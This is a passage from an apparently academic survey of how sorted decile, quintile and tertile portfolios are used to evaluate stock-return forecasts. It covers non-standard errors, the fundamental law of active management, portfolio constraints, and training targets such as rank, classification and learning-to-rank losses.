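The smallest-step test assumes that returns either rise at every step or never rise at all, so it can go wrong when they rise at only some steps, as Romano and Wolf (2013) describe in *Testing for Monotonicity in Expected Asset Returns*. Suppose returns rise steeply at eight steps, but deciles 5 and 6 have exactly the same expected return. The measured step between those two will be positive by chance half the time, and the other eight will almost always be positive. Because all nine steps are rarely positive when returns are flat, the test will report a rise at every step in more than half of all samples. Romano and Wolf proposed alternative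 tests without this problem.

A significant result on the original test is therefore strong evidence that the forecasts contain information, but weaker evidence that every step between deciles is real. The average returns of all ten deciles, with their standard errors, show which steps are in doubt.

### How many groups to form

Cattaneo and colleagues treat a sort as an estimate of the unknown curve linking a characteristic to returns. They derived the number of groups that makes this estimate most accurate and concluded that it may be much larger than five or ten. Their framework also lets researchers sort on one characteristic while controlling for others, as in a regression.

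A simplified calculation shows why the best number can be so large. Suppose that expected returns rise in a straight line by $b$ from the bottom of the ranking to the top, and that a researcher forms $J$ groups of equal size. The average return of the top group is $b/(2J)$ below the top of the line, and that of the bottom group is $b/(2J)$ above its lowest point. The spread therefore understates the full rise by $b/J$. More groups reduce this error, but each group then holds fewer stocks. Over $T$ months the mean squared error, leaving out shared risk, is

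$$MSE(J)=\frac{b^2}{J^2}+\frac{2\sigma_\varepsilon^2J}{NT},$$

which is smallest when

$$J^3=\frac{b^2NT}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

If monthly returns rise by 2 percentage points from the bottom of the ranking to the top, and stock-specific volatility is 15%, the best number of groups is 34 for 6,200 stocks over 360 months and 10 for 500 stocks over 120 months.

With 34 groups, each leg holds only 3% of the stocks, far from Kelley's 27%, because the two calculations have different goals. Forming 34 groups gives the best estimate of how much more the very highest-ranked stocks earn than the very lowest, whereas the 27% cutoff gives the best chance of detecting that a ranking contains any information. Kelley's goal is the relevant one for judging whether a forecasting model has skill. Using 34 groups suits a researcher who wants to draw the return curve in detail, and who would look at all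 the groups instead of subtracting the lowest group's return from the highest's.

### How much do researchers' choices matter?

A standard error measures the uncertainty from which months happened to be in the sample, but not the effect of the researcher's decisions, such as whether to drop small companies. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstandard Errors*, measured that effect by asking 164 research teams to test the same hypotheses on the same data. The teams' estimates differed, and the standard deviation of such estimates across researchers or methods is called the non-standard error.

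Walter and colleagues measured non-standard errors by running every combination of 14 common choices. Seven concern which stocks to include, such as whether to drop financial companies, companies with losses or shares priced below $5. The other seven concern how to build the portfolios, including the number of groups, the weights, the source of the breakpoints and how often to rebalance. For characteristics from annual accounts, there are 69,120 combinations.

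The average spread across the 40 characteristics was 0.37% a month. The average non-standard error was 0.15 points, slightly larger than the average standard error of 0.14. If the two are independent, their combined uncertainty is about 0.2 points, more than half the spread.

The number of groups had the largest effect on monthly returns. Switching between quintiles and deciles, with everything else unchanged, changed a portfolio's return by an average of 1.04 percentage points a month, compared with 0.99 for switching between equal and value weights and 0.91 for including or excluding companies with losses. These changes went in both directions and partly cancelled over time, so the average spreads differed by much less.

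Deciles also make results more sensitive to the researcher's other choices. For portfolios sorted on company size, the non-standard error was 0.14 points with quintiles and 0.29 with deciles. The smallest tenth of companies differs greatly depending on whether the researcher has already removed microcaps.

Part of what these studies call error is a real difference between portfolios, such as the gap between decile and quintile spreads. In the market-adjusted results of Walter and colleagues, average alphas were 0.51% with deciles and 0.40% with quintiles, and this gap accounts for roughly an eighth of the variance across versions. Readers can allow for this difference if they know which cutoff a study used. The uncertainty is greater when researchers report one version without saying how many others they tried.

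### The same problem with machine learning

Machine learning adds choices about how to train the model. Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach (2024), in *Design Choices, Machine Learning, And The Cross-section Of Stock Returns*, trained 1,056 models on US stocks, excluding microcaps, with 207 published predictors. They varied seven choices, including the algorithm, the return the model learns to forecast, and the length of the training window. They judged every model by its decile spread, so none of the variation in results comes from the cutoff.

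The spreads ranged from 0.13% to 1.98% a month, and the annual Sharpe ratios from 0.08 to 1.82. The non-standard error was 59% larger than the standard error. One of the most influential choices was how to treat predictors after they were published, which affects how much a model benefits from hindsight. The choice of which predictors to leave out had little effect.

A study by Lalwani, Meshram and Jindal, summarized in Quantpedia's *The Impact of Methodological Choices on Machine Learning Portfolios*, also varied the sample and the portfolio, for a total of 1,152 strategies. Average returns were higher with equal weights, when small companies and low-priced shares were included, and with deciles instead of quintiles. A longer training window raised the average return of neural networks from 0.87% to 1.41% a month, but that of boosted trees only from 1.41% to 1.45%. The gap between the two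 methods therefore shrank from 0.54 to 0.04 percentage points a month.

Removing microcaps and using value weights reduced the non-standard errors, but they were still about as large as the standard errors. In the table comparing the studies, the ratio is the non-standard error divided by the standard error. The figures for Menkveld and colleagues and for Lalwani, Meshram and Jindal are as cited by Chen and colleagues.

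| Study | What varied | Number of versions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menkveld and colleagues | Research teams | 164 | 1.60 |
| Walter and colleagues | Sample and portfolio choices, one characteristic at a time | Up to 69,120 per characteristic | 1.11 |
| Soebhag and colleagues, 2022 version | Construction of 11 factors | 256 per factor | 1.20 |
| Chen and colleagues | Training of the forecasting model | 1,056 | 1.59 |
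| Lalwani, Meshram and Jindal | Sample, training and portfolio | 1,152 | 1.99 |

The ratios are not directly comparable, because a longer sample lowers the standard error without changing how much researchers disagree, and because each team decided which choices to vary. In the 2022 version of the study by Soebhag and colleagues, the value factor's Sharpe ratio ranged from 0.18 to 1.24 depending on how the factor was constructed. In the published version, taking breakpoints from all exchanges instead of the NYSE had the largest effect, raising the average Sharpe ratio across factors from 0.46 to 0.63.

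### The sign rarely changes

The direction of the results is much more stable than their size. Across all the versions Walter and colleagues computed, 98% of the average spreads had the sign the original study reported, and 65% also had a t-statistic above 1.96. None of the 1,056 machine-learning models of Chen and colleagues had a negative average spread. A researcher could exaggerate a spread by choosing a convenient method, but could seldom make a losing signal look profitable.

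Walter and colleagues argue that trying many methods checks a published result better than demanding ever higher t-statistics. But all the methods use largely the same stocks and decades, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation. A pattern that arose by luck in the US market between 1968 and 2021 would show up with most of them. The 40 characteristics also come from published studies, which tend to report predictors that worked in these data.

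Some spreads do change sign. One measure of skewness, a stock's tendency to have rare large gains or losses, had the expected sign in only 62% of versions. Beyer and Bauckloh tested 116,640 combinations of methods and did not find a consistently positive carbon premium, the extra return that some studies report for companies with high emissions. Unexpected changes in public concern about climate helped to explain why.

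A positive spread is also weak evidence of which of two models is better. Chen and colleagues found that models that can learn curved relationships, such as neural networks, beat linear regressions significantly only under certain training choices. One was to forecast each stock's return relative to the market instead of its return above the bill rate. Soebhag and colleagues recommend comparing factors only if they were built the same way, and the same rule makes sense for forecasting models.

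Walter and colleagues would go further and report results for every combination of choices. Lalwani, Meshram and Jindal think this takes too much computation for machine learning, because many of the choices require retraining the model. They suggest reporting results for the few choices that matter most, such as weights and the treatment of small companies. Changing the cutoff doesn't require retraining, so a study can report decile, quintile and tertile spreads from the same forecasts with little extra computation.

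## Do quintile and tertile spreads describe a diversified investor's returns better?

Wong and colleagues make a claim about investors when they compare their two networks. They argue that someone with a well-diversified portfolio relies more on forecasts near the middle of the ranking, so that the investor's returns look more like quintile or even tertile spreads than decile spreads. They give the claim one sentence and no separate test, but it can be broken into three steps:

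1. A diversified investor holds many stocks.
2. An investor who holds many stocks has to use the middle of the ranking.
3. The investor's return therefore resembles the spread between two wide groups.

The argument for quintile and tertile spreads works well for investors who choose from a few hundred stocks or cannot sell short, but it is much weaker for those who can buy and short thousands of stocks.

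### How many stocks a decile holds

Wong and colleagues removed the smallest companies, which left 2,600 US stocks. The long and short sides of a decile portfolio therefore hold about 260 stocks each, which is already well diversified. In a narrower market, a decile holds far fewer.

The table shows the number of stocks on each side at three cutoffs. The last column estimates the decile spread's monthly volatility from company-specific news, assuming such news gives each stock a volatility of 15% a month.

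| Stocks to choose from | Total | Decile | Quintile | Tertile | Noise in the decile spread (% a month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US stocks | 6,200 | 620 | 1,240 | 2,067 | 0.9 |
| US stocks without the smallest | 2,600 | 260 | 520 | 867 | 1.3 |
| S&P 500 | 500 | 50 | 100 | 167 | 3.0 |
| CSI 300 (large Chinese companies) | 300 | 30 | 60 | 100 | 3.9 |

Large companies are usually less volatile than this, so the last two figures are probably too high. Even so, the model in the earlier example, with an IC of 0.04, had an expected decile spread of 2.11% a month, which company news would hardly obscure among 6,200 stocks but could easily obscure among 300.

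Missing data can further reduce the number of stocks available. *Supply Chain Propagation of Textual Signals* (Yılkı, 2026) predicts returns from companies' supply-chain links and the text of their annual reports. The sample covers 255 companies in the S&P 500, but its 24,723 monthly observations over 174 months average only about 142 companies a month, so a decile would hold about 14 stocks.

An investor can also own thousands of stocks without using the middle of the ranking. A fund with 90% of its money in an index and 10% in the top decile is diversified, yet it beats the index by a tenth of the top decile's lead. With the three-layer network of Gu and colleagues, whose top decile beat the average stock by 1.63% a month with equal weights, the fund would beat the index by about 0.16% a month before costs. How well the network ranked the other nine deciles would not affect this result.

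### Wider groups in a narrow market

Abe and Nakayama (2018), in *Deep Learning for Forecasting Stock Returns in the Cross-Section*, used tertiles and quintiles rather than deciles because they had few stocks and wanted at least a few dozen in each group. They forecast the next month's returns for companies in the MSCI Japan Index, which covers about 85% of the Japanese market's value. Their sample averaged 336 stocks a month from 2002 to 2016, which gave about 112 stocks a side for tertiles and about 67 for quintiles.

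The table covers three of the seven forecasts used to build portfolios. Returns are per year, before trading costs, and the ratios divide return by volatility.

| Model | Rank IC | Tertile return (%) | Tertile ratio | Quintile return (%) | Quintile ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.058 | 9.04 | 1.23 | 10.72 | 1.12 |
| Network, 6 hidden layers | 0.059 | 9.52 | 1.24 | 11.59 | 1.22 |
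| Network, 3 hidden layers | 0.058 | 8.41 | 1.11 | 12.32 | 1.29 |

Among the seven forecasts, the network with three hidden layers had the best ratio with quintiles and the worst with tertiles. The random forest had the worst ratio with quintiles and the second best with tertiles.

The difference comes from the stocks that are in the outer thirds of the ranking but not in the outer fifths. A tertile's return is an average over its stocks, so we can calculate the spread these stocks earned from the two published spreads. It was about 6.5% a year with the random forest's ranking but only 2.5% with the three-layer network's. A manager would have preferred the random forest if required to hold a tertile of 112 stocks a side, but the network if allowed to hold a quintile of 67.

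The reversal may be due to chance, however. The two models' ratios differ by 0.12 with tertiles and 0.17 with quintiles. Even if their portfolios had a correlation of 0.9, those gaps would be only about 1.0 and 1.4 standard errors over fifteen years. Wider groups did not generally improve the ratios either. The average ratio across the seven forecasts was 1.18 with tertiles and 1.20 with quintiles.

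Another way to handle a market with few stocks is to rely less on sorted portfolios. *Diversification Across Predictors* (Li, 2026) combined linear and nonlinear models to forecast the daily returns of CSI 300 stocks, and the combination's rank IC was more than 13% higher than that of neural networks alone. The paper also tested portfolios, but the rank IC uses all 300 stocks instead of the 30 in each extreme decile.

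### A portfolio that uses every forecast

The most direct way to use the whole ranking is a score-weighted portfolio, which holds every stock in proportion to how far its forecast lies above or below average. The investor buys stocks with a positive score $x_i$, the same score used to calculate the IC, and shorts those with a negative one.

To compare this portfolio with a decile spread, each side must add up to one dollar. If scores follow a bell curve, half the stocks have positive scores, and those scores add up to $0.399N$, where $N$ is the number of stocks. The weights are therefore

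$$w_i=\frac{x_i}{0.399\,N}.$$

The average of $x_i r_i$ across stocks equals $IC\times\sigma$, so the portfolio's return is

$$\sum_i w_i r_i=\frac{1}{0.399}\times\frac1N\sum_i x_i r_i=2.51\times IC\times\sigma.$$

Qian and Hua (2004), in *Active Risk and Information Ratio*, derive a similar result for portfolios that adjust each stock's weight for its risk.

Under the normal benchmark, the multiple is 2.80 for a quintile spread and 2.18 for a tertile spread. The score-weighted return lies between them and matches the spread between the top and bottom 26% of stocks, approximately. For a model with an IC of 0.04 and a $\sigma$ of 15%, the score-weighted return is 1.50% a month, compared with 2.11% for the decile spread.

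The score-weighted portfolio is also less noisy. If every stock has the same stock-specific volatility $\sigma_\varepsilon$, the noise in the portfolio's return is

$$\sigma_\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon}{0.399\sqrt N}.$$

Dividing the return by the noise gives

$$IC\,\sqrt N\,\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_\varepsilon}=\sqrt{2N}\;IC\,\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_\varepsilon}\times 0.707.$$

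The corresponding factor is 0.555 for deciles, 0.626 for quintiles and 0.636 for a 27% cutoff, which is the best single cutoff. To detect the same skill, a decile test would need 62% more months of data than a test of the score-weighted portfolio, and a quintile test would need 28% more.

The improvement comes from changing position sizes gradually along the ranking instead of dropping them to zero at a breakpoint. The portfolio still puts 44% of the long side's money in the top decile and 70% in the top quintile, because those stocks have the highest scores.

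Score weighting has less benefit in a large market because stocks move together. Under the assumptions used earlier for shared risk, it gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.01 with 100 stocks, compared with 0.88 for deciles and 0.95 for quintiles. With 6,200 stocks, the ratios are 1.47 for score weighting and 1.46 for deciles. These results support Wong and colleagues' claim about the size of an investor's return, but they give an investor with thousands of stocks little reason to prefer score weighting to deciles.

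### When forecasts bunch in the middle

The calculation assumes that forecasts follow a bell curve. If a model can't tell the middle stocks apart, it may give them nearly the same forecast, and their scores will be close to zero. In the extreme case, the middle eight deciles all get the average forecast, so the investor holds only the top and bottom deciles and the score-weighted return is the decile spread.

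DNN, one of the two networks that Wong and colleagues compared, partly fits this case. Its forecasts for deciles 3 to 7 are within 0.62 percentage points of each other, while its forecast for the top decile is 0.90 points above that for decile 9. An investor who weighted stocks by DNN's forecasts would put about 55% of the long side in the top decile, compared with 41% using OES's forecasts, which separate the middle stocks more clearly.

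The table gives each network's estimated monthly spread under three weighting rules. The estimates use the published decile averages and treat all stocks in a decile as having the same forecast.

| How the investor weights stocks | DNN (%) | OES (%) | Lead of OES |
|---|---|---|---|
| By rank, with the same bell-curve scores for both networks | 1.44 | 1.64 | 14% |
| By each network's own forecasts | 1.58 | 1.62 | 3% |
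| By own forecasts, with less money in volatile stocks | 1.27 | 1.39 | 10% |

When stocks are weighted by the networks' own forecasts, OES leads DNN by only 3%, closer to its 1% lead in decile spreads than to its 9% lead in quintile spreads. DNN ranks stocks in the middle poorly, but an investor following its forecasts would put little money in those stocks. The decile spread is therefore a better guide than the quintile spread to which network this investor should choose.

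The quintile spread is a better guide than the decile spread to how much the investor would earn. DNN's estimated return of 1.58% is much closer to its quintile spread of 1.75% than to its decile spread of 2.39%.

Volatility pushes money back towards the middle. Clarke, de Silva and Thorley (2006), in *The Fundamental Law of Active Portfolio Management*, show that if stocks' specific movements are unrelated, the best weight for a stock is proportional to its forecast divided by its variance:

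$$w_i\propto\frac{\alpha_i}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the forecast return beyond what the market explains, and $\sigma_i$ is the stock-specific volatility. The last row of the table applies this rule, assuming volatilities of 22% a month in the extreme deciles and 15% elsewhere. A stock in an extreme decile then gets less than half the weight it would otherwise have. The top decile's share of DNN's long side falls from 55% to 36%, and the estimated spread falls to 1.27%, close to the 1.31% that DNN earned with three deciles in each group.

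As with the two networks' quintile spreads, leads this small are not reliable evidence that OES is better.

### The fundamental law and the transfer coefficient

Professional investors often judge a strategy against an index by its information ratio, the average difference between the strategy's return and the index's divided by the volatility of that difference. In 1989, the investment researcher Richard Grinold linked this ratio to forecasting skill in what he called the fundamental law of active management.

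The law follows from the weighting rule above. Grinold's method for turning scores into forecasts is

$$\alpha_i=IC\times\sigma_i\times x_i,$$

so the same score implies a larger forecast for a more volatile stock. With the best weights and unrelated stock-specific movements, the information ratio is

$$IR=\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}=IC\,\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}=IC\,\sqrt N.$$

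A little skill can be valuable if the investor applies it to many stocks. With an IC of 0.04 and 500 stocks, the formula gives an information ratio of 0.89 a month, or 3.1 a year.

That figure is unrealistically high, partly because forecasts tend to fail for many stocks at once. Qian and Hua instead divide the average IC by the standard deviation of the IC over time. For 500 stocks, the fundamental law implies a monthly IC standard deviation of about 0.045. If it were 0.10, the information ratio would be 0.4 a month, or 1.4 a year.

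A test of 60 strategies on Russell 3000 stocks from 1987 to 2003 measured how much risk the usual calculation misses. Each strategy was designed, using a standard risk model, to have a volatility of 5% a year relative to the index. Actual volatility averaged 7.7% and reached 13.1% for the riskiest strategy.

The fundamental law also assumes that the investor can hold the best weights. Clarke, de Silva and Thorley (2002), in *Portfolio Constraints and the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, added a transfer coefficient (TC) to measure how closely the actual portfolio follows the forecasts:

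$$IR=TC\times IC\times\sqrt N,\qquad TC=\text{correlation}\left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\sigma_i},\;w_i\sigma_i\right).$$

Here $w_i$ is the stock's weight in the portfolio minus its weight in the index. A portfolio with the best weights has a TC of 1, and typical restrictions lower it to between 0.3 and 0.8. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, still teaches the version of the law that includes constraints.

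Sorting stocks into groups also lowers the TC, because it replaces graded positions with equal ones. If all stocks are equally volatile and scores follow a bell curve, the TC for a long-short portfolio with cutoff $p$ is $\sqrt2\,\varphi(z)/\sqrt p$. For a long-only fund that buys the top group and compares itself with an equal-weighted index of all the stocks, it is

$$TC_{\text{long-only}}=\frac{\varphi(z)}{\sqrt{p\,(1-p)}}.$$

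| Stocks in each group | TC, long-short | TC, long-only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 33% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A long-short investor again does best with a cutoff near 27%, but a long-only fund gets the highest information ratio by holding the top half of the ranking. The fund cannot short stocks, so the most it can bet against one is that stock's weight in the index. A fund that buys only the top decile makes the same small bet against a stock at the 89th percentile as against the worst stock. If it holds the top half, its bets on the better stocks are as large as its bets against the worse ones.

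This is the strongest support for Wong and colleagues' claim, but the higher ratio comes with a lower return. For a model with an IC of 0.04 and a $\sigma$ of 15%, the top half beats the index by 0.48% a month, while the top decile beats it by 1.05%. A fund that can tolerate large differences from its index may still prefer the top decile.

### How restrictions force investors towards the middle

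A limit on position size matters more when fewer stocks are available. A fund that can put at most 1% of its money in any one stock has to own at least 100 stocks. That is a fifth of the S&P 500 and a third of the CSI 300, but only 4% of the 2,600 stocks that Wong and colleagues kept. A fund that must also match the index's weight in each industry has to buy the best stocks in every industry, even where those stocks rank only in the middle of the market.

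Clarke and colleagues show how such rules reduce performance in a 2006 paper, using a portfolio of 21 national stock markets. They gave the countries random scores and assumed an IC of 0.10, so the example demonstrates the calculation, not a real forecasting method. The portfolio could not hold short positions, and no country's weight could differ from its index weight by more than 20 percentage points.

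Without the restrictions, the best portfolio would have held 32.8 percentage points less of France than the index did. France made up only 9.2% of the index, so the restricted portfolio could hold at most 9.2 points less. It could still hold far more of a small market than the index did. Portugal, which had the highest score, made up 0.4% of the index and 20.4% of the portfolio.

The restrictions lowered the expected information ratio from 0.45 to 0.30 a month, a TC of 0.67. They also made the portfolio's results a poorer test of the forecasts. Differences in forecasting success explain only about 45% (the square of the TC) of the variation in the portfolio's return relative to the index. The rest comes from gaps between the weights the investor wanted and the weights the rules allowed.

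Restrictions therefore make wide groups a better approximation of many funds' returns, but no single cutoff is right for every fund. A long-only fund with small positions, a fund that matches the index's industry weights and a long-short fund would hold different portfolios based on the same forecasts.

### Testing the portfolio the investor would hold

Researchers can avoid choosing a cutoff on the investor's behalf by specifying the investor's rules and measuring the portfolio that results. Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance*, write the portfolio's return as

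$$R_t=\sum_i w_i(\hat r_{1,t},\dots,\hat r_{N,t})\;r_{i,t},$$

where the weight of each stock can depend on the forecasts for all stocks. The rule that sets the weights could be a decile sort, score weighting or a program that searches for the best portfolio under a set of restrictions.

Their method measures how much each group of model inputs contributes to the portfolio's performance. It adds the groups in many different orders and averages the change in performance from adding each one. They applied it to US stocks from 1973 to 2021, using boosted trees with 207 company characteristics. They excluded microcaps and formed value-weighted portfolios from the top and bottom fifths of stocks by predicted return.

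The portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 1.80, compared with 0.47 for the market. Past price momentum added 4.50 percentage points to the yearly return but also 2.34 points to volatility, so it raised the Sharpe ratio by only 0.15. Information about earnings added 2.50 points of return while slightly lowering volatility, and raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.20. The input that adds the most return may therefore not be the one that helps an investor most. But the test was still a long-short sort, so it does not show what a more restricted investor would have earned.

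Pinelis and Ruppert (2023), in *Maximizing Portfolio Predictability with Machine Learning*, test a portfolio closer to a typical fund's. They used only S&P 500 stocks, ruled out short sales in their main portfolio and capped each position. They chose weights that made the portfolio's return as predictable as possible. Between 1990 and 2020, that portfolio beat the index in some periods and trailed it in others. Results improved when they weighted stocks the same way within the top deciles, which favored stocks with high forecasts and the most predictable past returns. An investor who buys only top-ranked stocks can therefore earn a different return from the one in a standard decile table.

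Researchers can go further and include trading costs when they choose the portfolio. *Deep Learning in Asset Pricing* (2019) argues that researchers who want the best portfolio should forecast returns and choose holdings in one step, so that the model searches for signals that remain useful under the investor's restrictions and trading costs.

*Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier* (Jensen, Kelly and colleagues, 2023) proposes judging forecasts by the highest return an investor can earn after trading costs at each level of risk. Its main test covers 1981 to 2020 and an investor whose wealth reaches $10 billion by 2020. In this test, a standard long-short sort is not profitable after trading costs. A portfolio that uses the forecasts and the stocks' shared risks to find the best weights, but ignores costs, has a Sharpe ratio of about 2.0 before costs and loses money after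 them.

Jensen and colleagues compare two ways of accounting for trading costs. One forecasts returns first, then considers costs when choosing the portfolio, with extra adjustments to limit its positions. The other learns the portfolio weights directly from the stocks' characteristics, with costs included from the start. After costs, the direct method's Sharpe ratio is about 20% higher. It relies less on last month's price movements, a signal that fades quickly and requires heavy trading, and more on slower signals such as value and quality.

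Price impact also makes the best return available at each level of risk lower for a larger investor. Two diversified investors of different sizes may therefore hold different portfolios even if they have the same forecasts and risk tolerance, and neither portfolio has to resemble a decile, quintile or tertile.

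## Do other ranking measures and training targets favour the tails?

How researchers train a model partly determines where in the ranking it forecasts well. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss function, which is a penalty calculated on past data. If most of the loss comes from stocks with extreme returns, the model adapts mostly to those stocks. The decile spread also depends on the ends of the ranking, so such a model may score better on it than on a measure that counts every stock.

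### One month of returns, four training targets

The table shows five invented stocks and what four common targets make of their returns.

| Stock | Return (%) | Squared error of a zero forecast | Rank target | Class target | Beats the average? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1,600 | 1.0 | Winner | Yes |
| B | 6 | 36 | 0.5 | Middle | No |
| C | 2 | 4 | 0.0 | Middle | No |
| D | −3 | 9 | −0.5 | Middle | No |
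| E | −10 | 100 | −1.0 | Loser | No |

The usual loss is the squared error, $(r_i-\hat r_i)^2$, averaged over all stocks and months. If a model forecasts zero for all five stocks, stock A accounts for 91% of the loss. Training on this month would mostly push the model to fit stock A, even if its 40% gain was luck. For the same reason, microcaps, whose returns vary the most, have an outsized influence on the model.

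The forecast that minimizes squared error on average is the stock's expected return, and a decile spread is a difference between average returns. Squared error would therefore be the natural training target for a model meant to produce a large spread if data were unlimited. In a limited sample, though, a few lucky price jumps can distort the forecasts.

The rank target replaces each return with the stock's place in that month's order. Stocks A and E then each supply 40% of the squared error. The class target puts B, C and D in one class, so their order has no effect on the loss. In the last column, only stock A counts as a success, because its large gain pulls the average up to 7%.

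### Training on ranks discards the size of returns

Cakici and Zaremba compared these ways of preparing the target on more than 80,000 stocks in 35 countries from 1994 to 2024. According to Quantpedia's *Getting the Target Right in Return Prediction*, training on ranks instead of raw returns raised the average monthly alpha from about 1.0% to 1.9%. Transforming the company characteristics in the same ways mattered much less.

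Among microcaps, in equal-weighted portfolios and in many emerging markets, ranks did worse than targets that keep the size of returns, such as each return minus the month's average. Returns in these settings are widely dispersed or skewed by a few very large gains or losses.

Skewness can give one stock a higher expected return than another but a lower expected rank. Suppose one stock has a 10% chance of gaining 60% and a 90% chance of losing 4%, while another gains 1% every month. The risky stock has the higher expected return, 2.4%. But if returns across the market follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 15%, the risky stock lands on average at the 46th percentile of the month's returns and the steady one at the 53rd. A model that forecasts expected ranks perfectly would put the steady stock higher, but the opposite order would do better on a decile spread.

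No target was best everywhere, and the best one is hard to choose in advance. Quantpedia reports that picking the target with the best past performance added only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a month, because the best target kept changing.

### Training to pick winners and losers

*Machine Learning Classification and Portfolio Allocation* (2021), a working paper by Bai and Pukthuanthong, trains models on almost the same tenths of stocks that a decile spread compares. Each model estimates the probability that a stock will land in the top tenth of next month's returns, the bottom tenth or the 80% in between. The loss is the cross-entropy, which for one stock is

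$$-\log_2 Q(d),$$

where $Q(d)$ is the probability that the model gave to the class $d$ in which the stock landed. A probability of 50% for the right class costs 1 bit, and a probability of 10% costs 3.3 bits. It makes no difference to the loss whether a winner gained 30% or 300%.

The portfolio buys the 10% of stocks most likely to be winners and shorts the 10% most likely to be losers. Bai and Pukthuanthong leave out stocks that fall into both groups, while Han re-ranks them.

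They averaged the probabilities from a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees, and compared the results with regressions that had the same designs but used squared error. The inputs include 102 company characteristics, and the test covers US stocks from 1983 to 2021. The table gives annual Sharpe ratios from the July 2025 draft.

| Stocks and weights | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|
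| All stocks, value-weighted | 1.67 | 0.74 |
| All stocks, equal-weighted | 3.35 | 2.73 |
| Larger half, value-weighted | 1.15 | 0.49 |
| Larger half, equal-weighted | 1.50 | 0.99 |

Most of classification's value-weighted gain over regression comes from the short leg. Shorting the predicted losers had a Sharpe ratio of 0.20 with classification and −0.24 with regression, while the long legs had similar ratios of 0.89 and 0.80. An investor would therefore have to pay borrowing fees to get much of the improvement.

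The regressions are also a weak benchmark. Bai and Pukthuanthong re-estimated their models only every ten years, whereas the best networks of Gu and colleagues, re-estimated every year, had value-weighted Sharpe ratios above 1.1. The published version, *Machine Learning Classification and Portfolio Construction* (Bai and Pukthuanthong, 2026), has a stronger benchmark. Its value-weighted Sharpe ratios are 2.08 for classification and 1.39 for regression, so the gap shrinks from 0.93 to 0.69 but remains large. Classification's advantage persists after trading costs and grows when returns are split into more classes.

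These portfolios are good evidence that classification finds extreme performers, but they do not show which method orders the other 80% of stocks better.

### The probability of beating the market

He and colleagues use a simpler target, whether a stock's return is higher than the market's. If returns follow a bell curve, the probability is

$$P(r_i>r_m)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{E[r_i-r_m]}{\sigma(r_i-r_m)}\right),$$

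where $r_m$ is the market's return and $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. A stock expected to beat the market by 1% a month, with a volatility of 10% relative to it, has a 54% chance of doing so. One expected to beat it by 2%, with a volatility of 40%, has only a 52% chance. A sort on this probability therefore favours calm stocks over volatile ones with higher expected returns.

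The test covers US stocks from 1987 to 2020. About 46% of stocks beat the market in an average month, so a forecast that none would do so would have been right 54% of the time. The logistic regression was also right 54% of the time, yet its decile spread had a Sharpe ratio of 1.46 after the volatility adjustment. Accuracy depends only on whether each probability is above or below 50%, while the spread depends on the order of the probabilities. About 39% of stocks in the bottom decile beat the market, compared with 51% in the top decile.

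Complex models did little better than logistic regression with this target. The five neural networks had Sharpe ratios of 1.27 to 1.51, some above and some below the logistic regression's. He and colleagues conclude that the probability is easier to learn than the expected return. Their portfolios based on return forecasts had similar ratios, at most 1.43 after the same volatility adjustment. The two kinds of portfolio had a correlation of only 0.34 in the logistic case, and an equal mix had a ratio of 1.76.

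The published deciles give little evidence that training a model to predict whether a stock beats the market improves the middle of the ranking. That improvement might be expected because the dividing line falls in the middle of the returns. Before the volatility adjustment, the logistic regression's approximate quintile spread is 0.73 times its decile spread, compared with 0.71 for the value-weighted portfolios of Gu and colleagues' four-layer network.

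### Learning to rank

Search engines face a similar problem, since users care about the order of the results, not each page's exact score. Computer scientists developed learning-to-rank methods for this problem. Pointwise methods score each item separately, as an ordinary regression does. Pairwise methods penalize pairs of items in the wrong order, and listwise methods compare the whole predicted order with the actual one.

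A pairwise loss can still depend on the size of returns. *DeltaLag* (2025), a study of how some stocks' price moves follow others', starts from this one:

$$L=\sum_{i,j}\max\bigl(0,\,-(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)(r_i-r_j)\bigr).$$

For the same gap in forecasts, ranking stock E above stock A adds 12.5 times as much to the loss as ranking C above B, because the returns of E and A differ by 50 points and those of C and B by 4. *DeltaLag* uses a smoother version because such losses can be numerically unstable. RankNet, one of the oldest pairwise methods, uses only the correct order of each pair.

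Many learning-to-rank studies measure success by the normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which counts mistakes near the top of a list more heavily. Each item gets a grade $g$, here from 4 for the stock with the best return to 0 for the worst. If $g_i$ is the grade of the stock in position $i$, a common version for the first $k$ positions is

$$DCG=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{2^{g_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad NDCG=\frac{DCG}{DCG\text{ of the perfect order}}.$$

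The table applies it to the five stocks, with $k=5$, for a perfect ranking and two rankings that each contain one mistake.

| Ranking | DCG | NDCG | Rank IC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 21.35 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| B, A, C, D, E | 18.39 | 0.862 | 0.90 |
| A, B, C, E, D | 21.30 | 0.998 | 0.90 |

Swapping the best two stocks lowers NDCG by 0.138, while swapping the worst two lowers it by 0.002. The rank IC falls by 0.10 in both cases. NDCG therefore suits a fund that only buys stocks, but a long-short investor needs a second NDCG, calculated with the list and the grades reversed, to check the short leg.

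LambdaMART, a boosted-tree method, builds this emphasis into training. It weights each pair of items by how much NDCG would change if they swapped places, so in this example the pair A and B gets about 67 times the weight of the pair D and E.

### An early test on stocks

In *Building Cross-Sectional Systematic Strategies By Learning to Rank*, Poh, Lim, Zohren and Roberts tried four such methods on NYSE stocks, using only past price movements as inputs. Each month the portfolios bought 100 stocks and sold 100 short, about a tenth of the market on each side. The results are before trading costs.

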